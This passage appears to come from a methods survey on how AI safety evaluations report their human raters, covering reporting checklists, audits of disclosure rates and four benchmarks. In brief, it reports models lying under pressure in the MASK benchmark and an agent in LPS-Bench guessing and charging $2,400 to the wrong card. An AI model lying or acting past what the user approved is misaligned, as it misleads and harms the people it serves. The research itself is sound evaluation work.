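The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, requires authors who submit papers through its shared reviewing system to complete the Responsible NLP Checklist. The checklist's section on raters covers the full instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review, and basic demographic and geographic information. It doesn't ask about the number of raters, how much they agreed, or how their judgments were combined. Shimorina and Belz wrote in 2022 that such checklists did not cover the properties of human evaluations, which is too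 strong because this one covers instructions and recruitment.

The checklist can also be criticized for encouraging box-ticking. Many of its questions begin "Did you report" or "Did you discuss", so authors can truthfully answer "yes" after writing very little. A sentence such as "We recruited workers online and paid them fairly" gives readers almost no basis for judging the labels. Empty answers are harder to give when a form requires a number or the exact text that raters saw.

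Forms also need to let researchers report what they didn't do. The Human Evaluation Datasheet has standard answers for experiments with no quality checks, no ethics approval or no measure of agreement between raters. If a form instead required a minimum kappa, a common measure of that agreement, researchers could meet it just by screening out raters who disagree with the others.

In medicine, Jan Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. Its fifteen items suit studies of, for example, whether two radiologists see the same fracture. Authors following it define the population of raters they want to draw conclusions about and explain how they chose the number of raters and patients. They state whether raters worked independently and what information they had, report reliability with a measure of its uncertainty, and discuss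 what the result means in practice. GRRAS is stronger than most of the AI forms on blinding and repeated ratings, but it has no items on pay or on raters' ties to the authors.

### Forms for reports on AI systems

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" to mean a formal evaluation of an AI system by an organisation, which can be the developer itself. Its checklist covers the auditors' expertise, background, selection, pay and conflicts of interest, along with the access and time they had. Auditors are the people who carry out an evaluation, and they may hire others to label the answers. The same details would be well worth reporting for these raters. An early list of 24 topics included what human input an evaluation used and who provided it, but the final checklist has no such question and leaves the details of each method to specialised guides. A company could therefore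 complete an audit card without mentioning that crowdworkers had labelled every answer.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a long checklist and a website that displays information about published evaluations. The checklist is based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers, but only 63 of the recommendations concerned human evaluation. The checklist covers the recruitment, demographics, pay, consent and reliability of human judges. It also has questions on blinding, how researchers classified refusals and malformed answers, and how they tested an automated judge against independent checks.

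The website uses much less of this. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms duplicate work and that few people use them, so their software collects what others have already published, partly by having a language model summarise papers. One free-text field covers labelling method, quality control, agreement and human involvement, and there are separate fields for consent and for legal and ethical compliance. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the fields filled in, or about 3 of 28, partly because the software had a matching summary for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Automatic collection makes documentation less work, but it can't recover the number of raters if nobody published it.

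*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a guide for anyone who evaluates AI systems, including developers and governments. It comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the government department that includes Canada's AI safety institute. Under the guide, evaluators should share the scoring instructions they gave to people, the prompt and version of any automated judge, and how extensively people checked automated scores. They should also report confidence intervals and their relationship with the developer. The guide doesn't cover how many people rated the answers, how evaluators recruited them or how well the raters agreed.

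ISED deals carefully with hazardous content. Some test questions describe how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and publishing a successful attack could help others repeat it. Under ISED, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under controls, and developers may need the full details to fix the problem. When evaluators can't publish a dataset, they should describe how they created and checked it, and possibly add invented examples.

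The risk of helping someone build a weapon is a good reason to withhold requests and answers, but not information about raters. Reporting that four chemists read each answer and that their agreement had an alpha of 0.55 would not help anyone build a weapon. Scoring instructions are a harder case, because a detailed rubric for judging weapons advice could reveal which steps matter most. A developer could publish a shortened rubric and give the full version to a government institute.

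| Framework | Who completes it | What it covers about raters | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements (2018 version) | Dataset creators, voluntarily | Demographics, native language, training | Agreement, aggregation, exclusions |
| Datasheets for datasets | Dataset creators, voluntarily | Who did the work, pay, ethics review, raw data | Raters' backgrounds, exact instructions, agreement |
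| CrowdWorkSheets | Dataset creators, voluntarily | Instructions, selection, pay, disagreement, individual and final labels | Raters per item, blinding, confidence intervals |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet 3.0 | Researchers, voluntarily unless an event requires it | Instructions, number, recruitment, training, ties to authors, aggregation, agreement, ethics review | Raters per item, blinding, prevalence, number of exclusions |
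| ACL checklist | Authors, as a condition of submission | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review, demographics | Number of raters, agreement, aggregation, exclusions |
| GRRAS | Authors of medical reliability studies, voluntarily unless a journal requires it | Number, sampling, training, independence, blinding, reliability with uncertainty | Pay, ties to authors |
| Audit Cards | Evaluators, voluntarily | Nothing separate from its questions about auditors | Almost everything about raters who aren't auditors |
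| Evaluation Cards website | Software, from published sources | One free-text field, plus consent and compliance | Separate entries for number, recruitment, blinding and exclusions |
| ISED guide | Evaluators, voluntarily | Scoring instructions, human checks on automated scores | Number, recruitment, agreement, pay |

### Ten minimum disclosures

No single framework covers everything a reader needs to assess a safety claim, but together they cover most of it. The ten *minimum disclosures* below combine the frameworks' questions and add some items they leave out, such as prevalence and the error rates of automated judges. The last column lists the claims a reader can't assess without each disclosure.

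| Disclosure | What to state | Closest existing question | Indispensable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct and instructions | The property judged and the exact text raters saw, with any time limit, permitted sources and "cannot tell" option | Human Evaluation Datasheet | All claims |
| 2. Raters | Number, recruitment, relevant expertise, language, ties to the authors | Human Evaluation Datasheet | Honesty, public values; safety if judging the harm takes expertise |
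| 3. Items | Number and method of selection | Human Evaluation Datasheet | Safety, honesty |
| 4. Raters per item and blinding | How many people judged each item, and what they could not see | GRRAS | Safety, honesty |
| 5. Training, screening and exclusions | Tests, pass marks, accuracy on known answers, and how many people or ratings the researchers removed | Human Evaluation Datasheet, without the counts | Honesty, public values |
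| 6. Agreement | Coefficient and variant, confidence interval, prevalence of each label | GRRAS, without prevalence | Safety |
| 7. Disagreements and dropped items | Voting rule or adjudication, and the treatment of refusals and unusable labels | Evaluation Cards checklist | All claims |
| 8. Uncertainty of the result | A confidence interval, and whether it allows for the choice of raters | ISED guide | All claims |
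| 9. Individual labels | The labels with anonymous rater identifiers, or the reason for withholding them | CrowdWorkSheets | Public values |
| 10. Error rates of an automated judge | Missed cases and false alarms for each category and model | Evaluation Cards checklist, in general terms | Any claim that relies on a judge |

The list is short enough to answer in a paragraph. For the comparison of models A and B, the developer might write:

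> Three employees who had not worked on either model scored all 1,000 answers for harm from 1 to 5. They are fluent in English, and none is an expert in medicine or security. The appendix contains their full instructions. Five people took a practice test of 40 answers, and two failed. Answers appeared in random order without the model's name. The 500 requests are a random sample from the company's test set; 400 are direct and 100 are set within a story. An answer counted as harmful if at least two raters gave it 3 or more, and refusals counted as harmless. For the raters' yes-or-no labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.54 to 0.66), and each rater called 10 or 11 percent of answers harmful. Model A's harm rate was 4 percentage points higher than the other model's by majority vote (0.3 to 7.7, allowing only for the choice of requests) and 1, 4 and 7 points higher according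 to the individual raters. Individual scores are public, but the requests are not because some concern weapons.

The developer would have to know nearly all of this to run the study, so writing it down takes an hour or two, plus some time to calculate the intervals. The bigger drawback for the developer may be that the claim looks weaker, since readers can now see that it rests on the judgments of three employees without relevant expertise, one of whom saw almost no difference between the models.

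Cost matters more when only one person has labelled each answer, because measuring agreement then means paying a second rater. Having someone relabel a random 200 of 1,000 answers would add 20 percent to the cost of rating. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reporting may be hard for small organisations, and ISED recommends matching disclosure to the risks and likely impact of the system. Students could reasonably omit the second rater if they say so, but a company using the result to justify releasing a model has less excuse.

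ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a confidence interval from 74 to 89 percent. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If people had marked the answers, the evaluator should add that the interval leaves out differences between raters.

Reuel and colleagues' review of the 730 recommendations includes a good example of reporting agreement. Two reviewers sorted the recommendations into four classes, such as "evaluation" and "audit". They agreed on 96.7 percent of 717 recommendations, with a kappa of 0.895 (interval 0.85 to 0.94). The paper reports that 82 percent of the recommendations fell into one class, that a third reviewer settled conflicts, and that the calculation excluded items one reviewer left blank.

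The same review shows why the instructions should be public too. The paper describes the two reviewers as working independently, but the published codebook instructs reviewers to flag items when "the current codings seem incorrect", and not just because another coding would be reasonable. If the second reviewer was checking the first one's labels, agreement would be high even if the two would have chosen different labels on their own. The codebook may describe a later stage of the work, so this isn't proof of a problem, but a reader who saw only the kappa would have had no reason to question whether the reviewers worked independently.

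Blinding can also fail because of how the task is laid out. Elangovan and colleagues warn that if one model's answer always appears first, the first impression can affect the whole comparison. They recommend shuffling the order for each item so that raters can't work out which model is which. When raters compare answers side by side, a paper therefore describes its blinding incompletely if it says only that raters did not see the models' names.

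### Privacy

Detailed information about raters can identify them. The Human Evaluation Datasheet includes a question about raters' other known characteristics, with numbers for each subgroup. Such details are usually harmless in a pool of 300 people, but "one woman over 60, from Brazil" would effectively identify someone in a pool of three employees. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising or aggregating such information about auditors, and the same approach works for raters. Researchers can use broad categories, or report only what bears on the claim, such as medical training for a study of medical advice.

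Individual labels carry a different risk because an identifier links all of one person's answers. Someone who knows that a colleague took part and remembers one of the colleague's answers might be able to find the rest. This could reveal the colleague's beliefs if the judgments are about abortion or religion, but it hardly matters if they are about whether computer code runs.

Researchers can reduce the risk of identifying raters by keeping demographic details in a separate file that isn't linked to the labels, but readers then can't check whether groups disagree. They can also give vetted researchers access to the linked data, or publish the share of each group that chose each answer. Whichever they choose, they should tell raters before the work starts, since it is hard to get consent from hundreds of crowdworkers afterwards. If researchers promised not to release individual labels, they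 should keep that promise and publish each rater's overall harm rate for each model, if it doesn't identify anyone.

The error rates of an automated judge can also be sensitive. If a company uses the same judge to block harmful answers in its product, a table showing that the judge misses 40 percent of harmful answers about one kind of weapon would help an attacker choose what to ask for. The company could publish error rates for broader categories and give the full table to an outside evaluator. Publishing only an overall accuracy figure would not be adequate.

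### Pay and ethics review

The ten disclosures exclude pay and ethics review because researchers owe these to raters whether or not any reader needs the information. Rating harmful content can mean reading about suicide or child abuse for hours. Raters deserve fair pay, a warning about what they will see, and the right to stop, and a paper should report these conditions even if its labels are perfect.

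Pay also affects the labels. If raters earn 10 cents per answer, someone who takes three minutes to check each one earns $2 an hour, while someone who takes 20 seconds earns $18. This rewards raters for skipping the check that the researchers need. The Human Evaluation Datasheet has a question on whether evaluators received money, another reward or nothing, but the answer wouldn't reveal this problem. Papers should report the amount, the typical time per item, and whether people earned a fixed wage, a rate per item or a bonus for agreeing with others. A bonus for agreement is especially important to disclose because it pays raters to guess what others will say.

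Ethics approval is weak evidence of the quality of human judgments. It shows that a committee considered the risks to participants, but the committee may not have considered, for example, whether three minutes is long enough to judge a long story. Good working conditions can still improve judgments, since a rater who can take breaks from disturbing material is probably more attentive. Papers should name the body that approved the work or state that it had no ethics approval.

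### Which disclosures a claim depends on

For a safety claim, such as "model B gives fewer harmful answers than model A", readers need to know how the developer chose the requests, whether raters were blind to the model, how refusals were scored, and how often raters agreed on the harmful answers in particular. If an automated judge did most of the labelling, its error rates for each model matter as much as any information about the raters. Individual labels would be useful, but each rater's harm rate for each model is enough.

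For an *honesty claim*, agreement between raters matters less than what they knew, what they could look up, how long they had, and how accurate they were on items with known answers. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to judge a statement as true when it is easy to read. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine had used agreement or rating scales to judge whether text was correct and complete. They recommend splitting a text into separate facts and checking each one. Someone else can then repeat the check behind a result such as "11 of 12 statements matched the source", while a score of 4 out of 5 for "accuracy" may be only an impression.

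A *claim about public values*, such as "most people consider this answer acceptable", depends above all on who took part. Readers need to know which population the researchers meant to represent, how they sampled it, and whom they excluded and why. Without that information, "most people" could mean most of the developer's employees. The spread of answers is the main result, so the paper should include individual labels or, if privacy prevents that, the share of people who chose each answer.

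## How often papers disclose these details

In 2026, three groups of researchers published audits of how often papers report details about their raters. One group found that 35 percent of papers reported recruitment, while another found 90 percent. Gaps like this come mostly from differences in what the auditors counted as reporting, so the rates are hard to interpret without each audit's definitions.

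### The three audits

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 citing four influential ones, including the InstructGPT paper. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two readers answered 13 questions about each paper. Most questions were about what the paper meant by "values", and one was about the number of raters.

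Mei and colleagues audited evaluations in which people judged longer texts written by language models, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. They started with 9,172 papers from the main ACL conferences of 2023 to 2025 and used keywords and language models to pick out 1,891 with such evaluations. They then drew 356 papers from 2024 and 2025 to read themselves, and 284 of these fit. For each paper, a reader checked 20 criteria, such as whether it reported the number of raters or their pay. If a paper had several human evaluations, the reader assessed only the first.

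The largest audit is *Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). It covers ACL publications from 2018 to 2025 and every kind of human labelling, whether people were building a dataset, judging a model's outputs or setting a score for models to beat. The researchers counted tasks instead of papers, because one paper may use students for one task and crowdworkers for another. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to search 1,995 papers with phrases such as "human evaluation" in the title or abstract, and it found 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 of them.

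### What papers report and leave out

The two larger audits overlap on many of the minimum disclosures:

| Detail reported | Evaluations of generated text, 2024–25 (284 papers) | All human labelling, 2018–25 (2,667 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 85% | 86% |
| Number of raters | 77% | 63% |
| Raters per item | – | 65% |
| Recruitment | 35% | 90% |
| Instructions | 52% | 34% |
| Training | 22% (any step to ensure quality) | 19% |
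| Filtering of ratings afterwards | 6% | 25% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% | 40% |
| Treatment of disagreements | 30% | 24% |
| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 10% | – |

More than half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read met 7 or fewer of the 20 criteria. Only five met more than 13, and none met them all. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16.

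Only 51 percent of papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed. No paper used a power analysis to choose its number of items. The typical evaluation had three raters and 170 items. If 10 percent of 170 answers are harmful, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, even before allowing for differences between raters. Without a confidence interval, readers have no warning that a 4-point gap between two models in an evaluation of that size could easily be chance.

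Neither audit recorded how often papers report blinding, the prevalence of each label, or the error rates of automated judges, or how often they provide access to individual labels.

The recruitment rates of 35 and 90 percent are compatible because the two studies defined recruitment differently. If a paper reports that three graduate students rated the answers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues would count recruitment as reported, because the paper names a group. Mei and colleagues looked for a platform or channel, such as Prolific or Upwork, so they would count the same sentence only as information about the raters' background, which 71 percent of their papers gave in some form. In the larger audit, crowdworkers did only 25 percent of the tasks from 2022 to 2025. A stated group such as students, experts or colleagues did 53 percent, and the authors did 11 percent, and few papers with these raters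 would have had a platform to name.

Even the more generous rate is little evidence of whether readers can judge the raters. A paper that describes its raters only as "three graduate students" does not disclose whether they work for the authors or know anything about the subject.

Mei and colleagues counted any description of what raters had to do as disclosure of the instructions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, whose audit was larger, applied a stricter definition that required guidelines another team could use to repeat the task. They found such guidelines for 34 percent of tasks.

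They also found that people who build datasets report more than people who evaluate models. The gap lasted throughout the period, and evaluation papers more often omitted recruitment, pay, training and quality control. A statistical model predicted whether a paper reported at least one of adjudication, filtering, training or an agreement coefficient, and the task's purpose was a much better predictor than its year. A likely reason for the gap is that a dataset is the main product of its paper, while a human evaluation may take up one paragraph near the end. Safety claims usually rest on evaluations, so the lower reporting rates are the relevant ones for those claims.

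Reporting doesn't seem to be better where raters matter most. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it was no better overall for subjective topics such as hate speech, bias and humour, and fewer than 35 percent of these tasks came with a statement that the raters were native speakers. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in papers that used human labels to check an automated judge.

### The number of raters in alignment papers

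The audit by Smart and colleagues is the closest to AI alignment, but its result on raters is hard to use. They report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 percent of the papers using human raters did not. If both figures described the same papers, the 29 would be the remaining 23 percent of about 126 papers, which is more than the 94 in the sample.

The 29 may be a count of readers' answers, not papers, because each paper had two readers and the audit's charts add up all readers' answers. In that case, 29 out of 126 answers would be 23 percent, and the 126 answers would come from 63 papers, but this is a guess. If 29 papers gave a number, the share that left it out depends on how many of the 94 used human raters, and could be anything up to 69 percent.

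The readers also disagreed a lot on this question. They gave the same answer 63.7 percent of the time, and kappa averaged 0.056 over four pairs of readers. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from all the readers, was higher at 0.348 but still low. Some of the disagreement may have been about whether the question applied, not whether a paper contained the number. The question applied only to papers in which people had supplied the preferences, and many of the papers reused existing preference data or had language models do the rating, so one reader could have answered "no" where the other answered "not applicable".

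Smart and colleagues describe their overall agreement as high, at around 85 percent, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70 percent, and only three are above 85. The readers settled some disagreements by discussion, so the higher figure may be their agreement afterwards.

The 77 percent figure is therefore too uncertain to quote as a rate for alignment research. In a somewhat firmer result from the same audit, Smart and colleagues found that 91 percent of the papers did not refer to a specific group of people whose values the system should follow. Readers gave the same answer on this question 80 percent of the time, although kappa was only 0.30. If the result is roughly right, few of these papers could support a claim about what the public wants.

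### Errors in the larger audits

The two larger audits also have problems. Mei and colleagues measured reliability on just five papers, at the end of the readers' training, by comparing three readers' answers with those agreed on by the two lead authors. The readers matched the agreed answers on 81 percent of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. After that, one person read each paper, though a lead author rechecked 105 of them.

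Mei and colleagues also wrote a sample paragraph about their own study to show others how to report a human evaluation briefly. The paragraph gives 73 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions. For multiple-choice questions, it gives a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3, while the methods section gives 0.46 to 0.52, so the audit would look less reliable to someone who read only the sample.

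Their appendix lists standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points, which is far too small. When 46 percent of 284 papers report agreement, the standard error is about 3 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 52 percent. The published values equal the correct ones divided by the square root of 500, the number of bootstrap samples. That calculation measures how precisely the simulation estimated its own average, so the result shrinks as more simulations are run. A chart caption in the same paper gives a believable range of 1 to 3 points.

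Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested their language model on 41 papers, in which people had identified 72 tasks. Two human readers agreed with each other on 79.2 percent of the details, with an average alpha of 0.585. The model agreed with the final human labels on 79.9 percent, with an alpha of 0.606. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the final labels came from discussion and adjudication. The model agreed with individual readers' labels from before any discussion on 74.8 percent, with an alpha of 0.602. It still seems about as reliable as a second human reader.

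The test papers were probably easier than average. The researchers began with 61 and dropped 20, either because readers couldn't settle how many tasks a paper contained or because it had more than three complicated ones. They didn't remove such papers from the 1,995 that the model assessed in the main audit.

The model's accuracy also varied by detail. It agreed with the people for 87.5 percent of tasks on whether raters had training, and for 71.9 percent on whether usable guidelines were available. If the model was equally accurate in the main audit and all its errors went in one direction, the true rate could be anywhere between 6 and 31 percent for training, and between 6 and 62 percent for guidelines. Errors in opposite directions probably partly cancel out. For filtering, even the two human readers agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.19, so the gap between 6 and 25 percent in the table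 above means little.

At least one published figure is wrong. An appendix table lists the share of tasks with a reported agreement value as over 99 percent, but also shows that about 60 percent of tasks had no agreement coefficient. The software may have counted "not reported" as a value. The 40 percent in the table above is therefore based on the counts of named coefficients.

### Whether the 2022 checklist helped

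The ACL introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues published counts for the four years before and the four years from then on, and many details became more common:

| Detail reported | 2018–21 | 2022–25 | On the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Pay, or that raters were unpaid | 37% | 63% | Yes |
| Recruitment | 87% | 92% | Yes |
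| Raters' gender | 1% | 8% | Yes, under demographics |
| Number of raters | 49% | 68% | No |
| Agreement coefficient | 34% | 42% | No |
| Treatment of disagreements | 23% | 24% | No |
| Raters per item | 69% | 63% | No |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, any improvement that was already under way looks like an effect of the checklist. To allow for this, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. They then fitted a trend to the scores, letting both its level and its slope change in 2022. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, stepped up modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

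A change in the kind of work people published may explain some of the slower rise, but not all of it. Evaluations of model outputs, which report fewer details, grew quickly in number after 2022. But scores for evaluations and for dataset tasks both levelled off at about the same time.

This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. Four years is a short period to estimate a trend, and nobody knows whether the early rise would have continued without a checklist. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, which may already have changed reporting habits. The ACL conferences also adopted theirs at different times. Scores at ACL and NAACL had been low but were similar to those at EMNLP after 2022, so the checklist may have helped weaker venues match stronger ones.

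The overall score is also a blunt measure of the checklist's effect, because it includes details that the checklist doesn't ask about. In the table, reporting of guidelines and pay, which are on the checklist, rose by 20 and 26 percentage points. Reporting of agreement, the treatment of disagreements and raters per item, which are not, rose by at most 8 points or fell, as one would expect if authors were responding to the checklist. The number of raters is an exception, since its reporting rose by 19 points although the checklist doesn't mention it. It may have become easier to report, because the share of tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 47 to 25 percent and a team of three experts is easier to count than a changing crowd. Comparing the yearly trends of details on and off the checklist would be a better test of its effect.

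### Human performance baselines

Some papers compare a model's score with a human baseline, which is the score of people who took the same test. A claim that a model is "superhuman" depends on who those people were and how hard they tried. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used research on measurement and AI evaluation to build a checklist for human baselines, and applied it to 115 of them. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly.

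*HumanVQA* (2026) reports a narrower audit of 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry. Of the 101 reports, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave its score. Only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one stated their screen resolution.

Some of the other 48 baselines may have had no time limit to report. But readers can't tell whether participants had unlimited time or 30 seconds per question, and a model outperforming hurried people is a much weaker result.

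Human baselines also matter for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can solve laboratory problems as well as a trained biologist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

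### Company reports

AI companies publish many of the most consequential safety claims in reports on their own models, and conference checklists don't apply to these reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. It finds noticeable gaps and suggests that companies could close many of them by adopting each other's best practices.

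Broader studies of companies contain less information about raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before.

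Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish their evaluation results but often give limited insight into the methods and too little detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. One of the paper's indicators covers the instructions companies give to people who produce training data, but a company could satisfy it without disclosing who judged the answers in its safety tests.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They scored each report on seven topics, from 0 for no information to 3 for a detailed account. One topic was the labour of people who label data or moderate content, and only 12 percent of the reports gave any information on it. None of the 33 models in the sample from April to September 2025 scored above zero on this topic.

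This topic covers workers and their conditions, so a report with a zero may still include the number of raters in an evaluation. The study's interviews with developers are more useful, because they help explain why companies disclose so little. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they support product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Reporting details about raters rarely meets any of these conditions.

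The work closest to this subject is *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, with particular attention to how the company selects and instructs raters. They argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. By the standards of survey research, they find weaknesses in how developers define the population, what the ratings measure and how developers combine them. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whether deployed systems reflect a range of values. The study makes an argument about one company's documents, so showing how common these gaps are would require a count across several companies.

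### What the rates imply for recent alignment papers

None of the three audits covers papers from 2026. Smart and colleagues stopped at 2024, and the papers that Mei and colleagues read themselves go up to the ACL conference in summer 2025. The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues includes 2025, but most of its tasks are unrelated to safety.

Mei and colleagues put 26 of their 284 papers in a category for safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). They sorted papers by word stems in the task description, including stems for "safety", "harm" and "jailbreak" but also "hallucination", "hate" and "privacy". A chart in their appendix breaks down reporting by type of task. They describe a similar pattern across the common types, with papers often giving the numbers of raters and items but seldom the other details. A sample of 26 is too small to reveal a moderate difference.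 If 12 of the 26 reported agreement, the 95 percent interval would run from just under 30 to about 65 percent.

ACL papers probably disclose these details more often than alignment research as a whole. They had to include a checklist and pass peer review, while many alignment papers first appear as preprints or company reports, which require neither. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also selected papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract, and such papers may describe it more fully. When they compared their selection with a random sample of 3,000 papers, the statistically significant differences went in both directions, averaged 5.2 percentage points, and were at most 18 points.

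A recent alignment paper with a human evaluation will probably report the number of raters and items. The instructions and an agreement coefficient each have roughly an even chance of appearing, and a confidence interval for the human ratings is unlikely. These are guesses about an average paper, and a reader who has a particular paper at hand can check it directly.

Estimating the rates for safety papers to within 5 percentage points would take a random sample of nearly 400. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that human reading and adjudication cost them about €6,300, or roughly €150 for each of the 41 papers they kept. At that rate, reading 400 papers could cost around €60,000. Their language model cost €8,300 for 1,995 papers, or about €4 each. Kim's two-stage design, in which a model processes every paper and people read a random sample, would suit this job well.

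## Recent alignment evaluations checked against the minimum disclosures

In each of four recent evaluations, an automated judge labelled most of the outputs and people checked a sample. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models answer students who may be vulnerable, and reported that every model scored below 2.5 out of 5 for safety. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models as agents on long computer tasks and found persistent unsafe behaviour. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented DiagSafe, which gives the judge a separate rubric for every prompt. DiagSafe's best judge agreed with people on 95.34 percent of responses. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty by putting 30 models under pressure to lie. Among the ten models whose rates it tabulates, the share of lies ranged from 27 to 63 percent.

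These four papers were hand-picked from papers that report human labels, so they cannot be used to estimate percentages for the field. The set includes no company system card and only one honesty evaluation, from 2025.

In the table, "absent" means only that the paper doesn't give the information. The MASK column covers only the main text, so an item marked with a dash may appear elsewhere in the paper.

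| Disclosure | CASTLE | LPS-Bench | DiagSafe | MASK, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct and instructions | Present, App. B.5 | Present, App. F | Present, App. E | Partial, §3 and §4.2: definition of lying |
| 2. Raters | Partial, §3.3: ten "experts", no backgrounds | Present, App. F | Partial, App. E: three, with experience but no ties | – |
| 3. Items | Partial, §3.3 and App. C.2: 4,000, models not named | Present, §4.1 | Partial, §4.2: 236, strata not named | Present, §4.2 |
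| 4. Raters per item and blinding | Partial, App. B.3: ten each, no blinding | Partial, App. F: two each, model's name not mentioned | Present, App. E | – |
| 5. Training, screening, exclusions | Absent | Absent | Partial, App. E: training only | – |
| 6. Agreement | Partial, App. B.3: three coefficients, no intervals | Partial, App. F: percent only | Partial, App. E: percent only | – |
| 7. Disagreements and dropped items | Partial, App. B.3: average of ten | Present, §4.1 and App. B | Partial, App. E: majority vote | Partial, §4.2–4.3: evasions |
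| 8. Uncertainty of the result | Absent | Absent | Absent | – |
| 9. Individual labels | Absent | Absent, as App. E states | Absent | – |
| 10. Judge's error rates | Partial, App. B.3: by quality and language | Partial, App. F: overall only | Partial, §4.2: overall only | Partial, §4.2: overall only |

### What the raters judged

All three safety papers publish their raters' instructions, which is better than usual, and the instructions change what some of the results mean.

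CASTLE's safety score is the average of three ratings: whether an answer recognises risks, whether it shows empathy, and whether it fits the particular student. In one published example, a student asks how to improve test scores quickly, and the model gives ordinary study tips. The student's profile describes an 18-year-old who is deeply depressed and has just failed. Under the instructions, an answer that ignores the student's background gets the lowest mark for fit. The raters and the judge see the profile, but in the setting that produced the headline result, the model sees only the question.

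When Jia and colleagues gave one model, QwQ-32B, the full profiles for 500 Chinese questions, its average score rose from 2.18 to 4.24. They state clearly that the low scores come from models without this information. The result is good evidence that context helps, but weaker evidence that models handle vulnerable students carelessly.

LPS-Bench defines "unsafe" broadly. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets with "the card we used last time". The agent finds three saved cards, guesses, and charges $2,400 to the chief executive's card. Most people would call that unsafe. But another of the nine risk types covers agents that waste time or computing power, for example by running tasks one after another when they could run at the same time. For a third type, the template for writing test cases specifies mistakes that cause only economic loss and wasted time and are "not unsafe".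 Readers can separate these cases because Chen and colleagues publish the templates and report results by risk type. Averaged across models, agents behaved safely in 7 percent of cases that invited a false assumption and 41 percent of those about waste.

For each case, the two LPS-Bench annotators applied the same written criterion as the judge. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applies the criteria much as people would, but not that the criteria capture harm. DiagSafe has a stronger design because its judge used a rubric written for the particular prompt, while the human raters saw only the general policy for that type of harm. High agreement is therefore evidence for the rubrics as well as for the judge.

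MASK compares a model's answers to detect lies, so no one has to tell from a single answer whether the model is lying. First, a prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model then gets neutral questions about the same fact, three times, to find out what it believes. A judge extracts the claim from each answer, and a program checks whether the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief. People only had to check the judge's extractions. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead, which is part of the definition of lying, into the scenarios rather than having the raters or the judge assess it.

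### Who the raters were

DiagSafe gives the clearest account of blinding. Three people with experience in AI safety evaluation or similar work first trained on its safety policies. They received only the prompt, the conversation, the response and the policy, so they couldn't see the judge's verdict or each other's labels. All three agreed on 231 of the 236 responses (97.88 percent) before any discussion.

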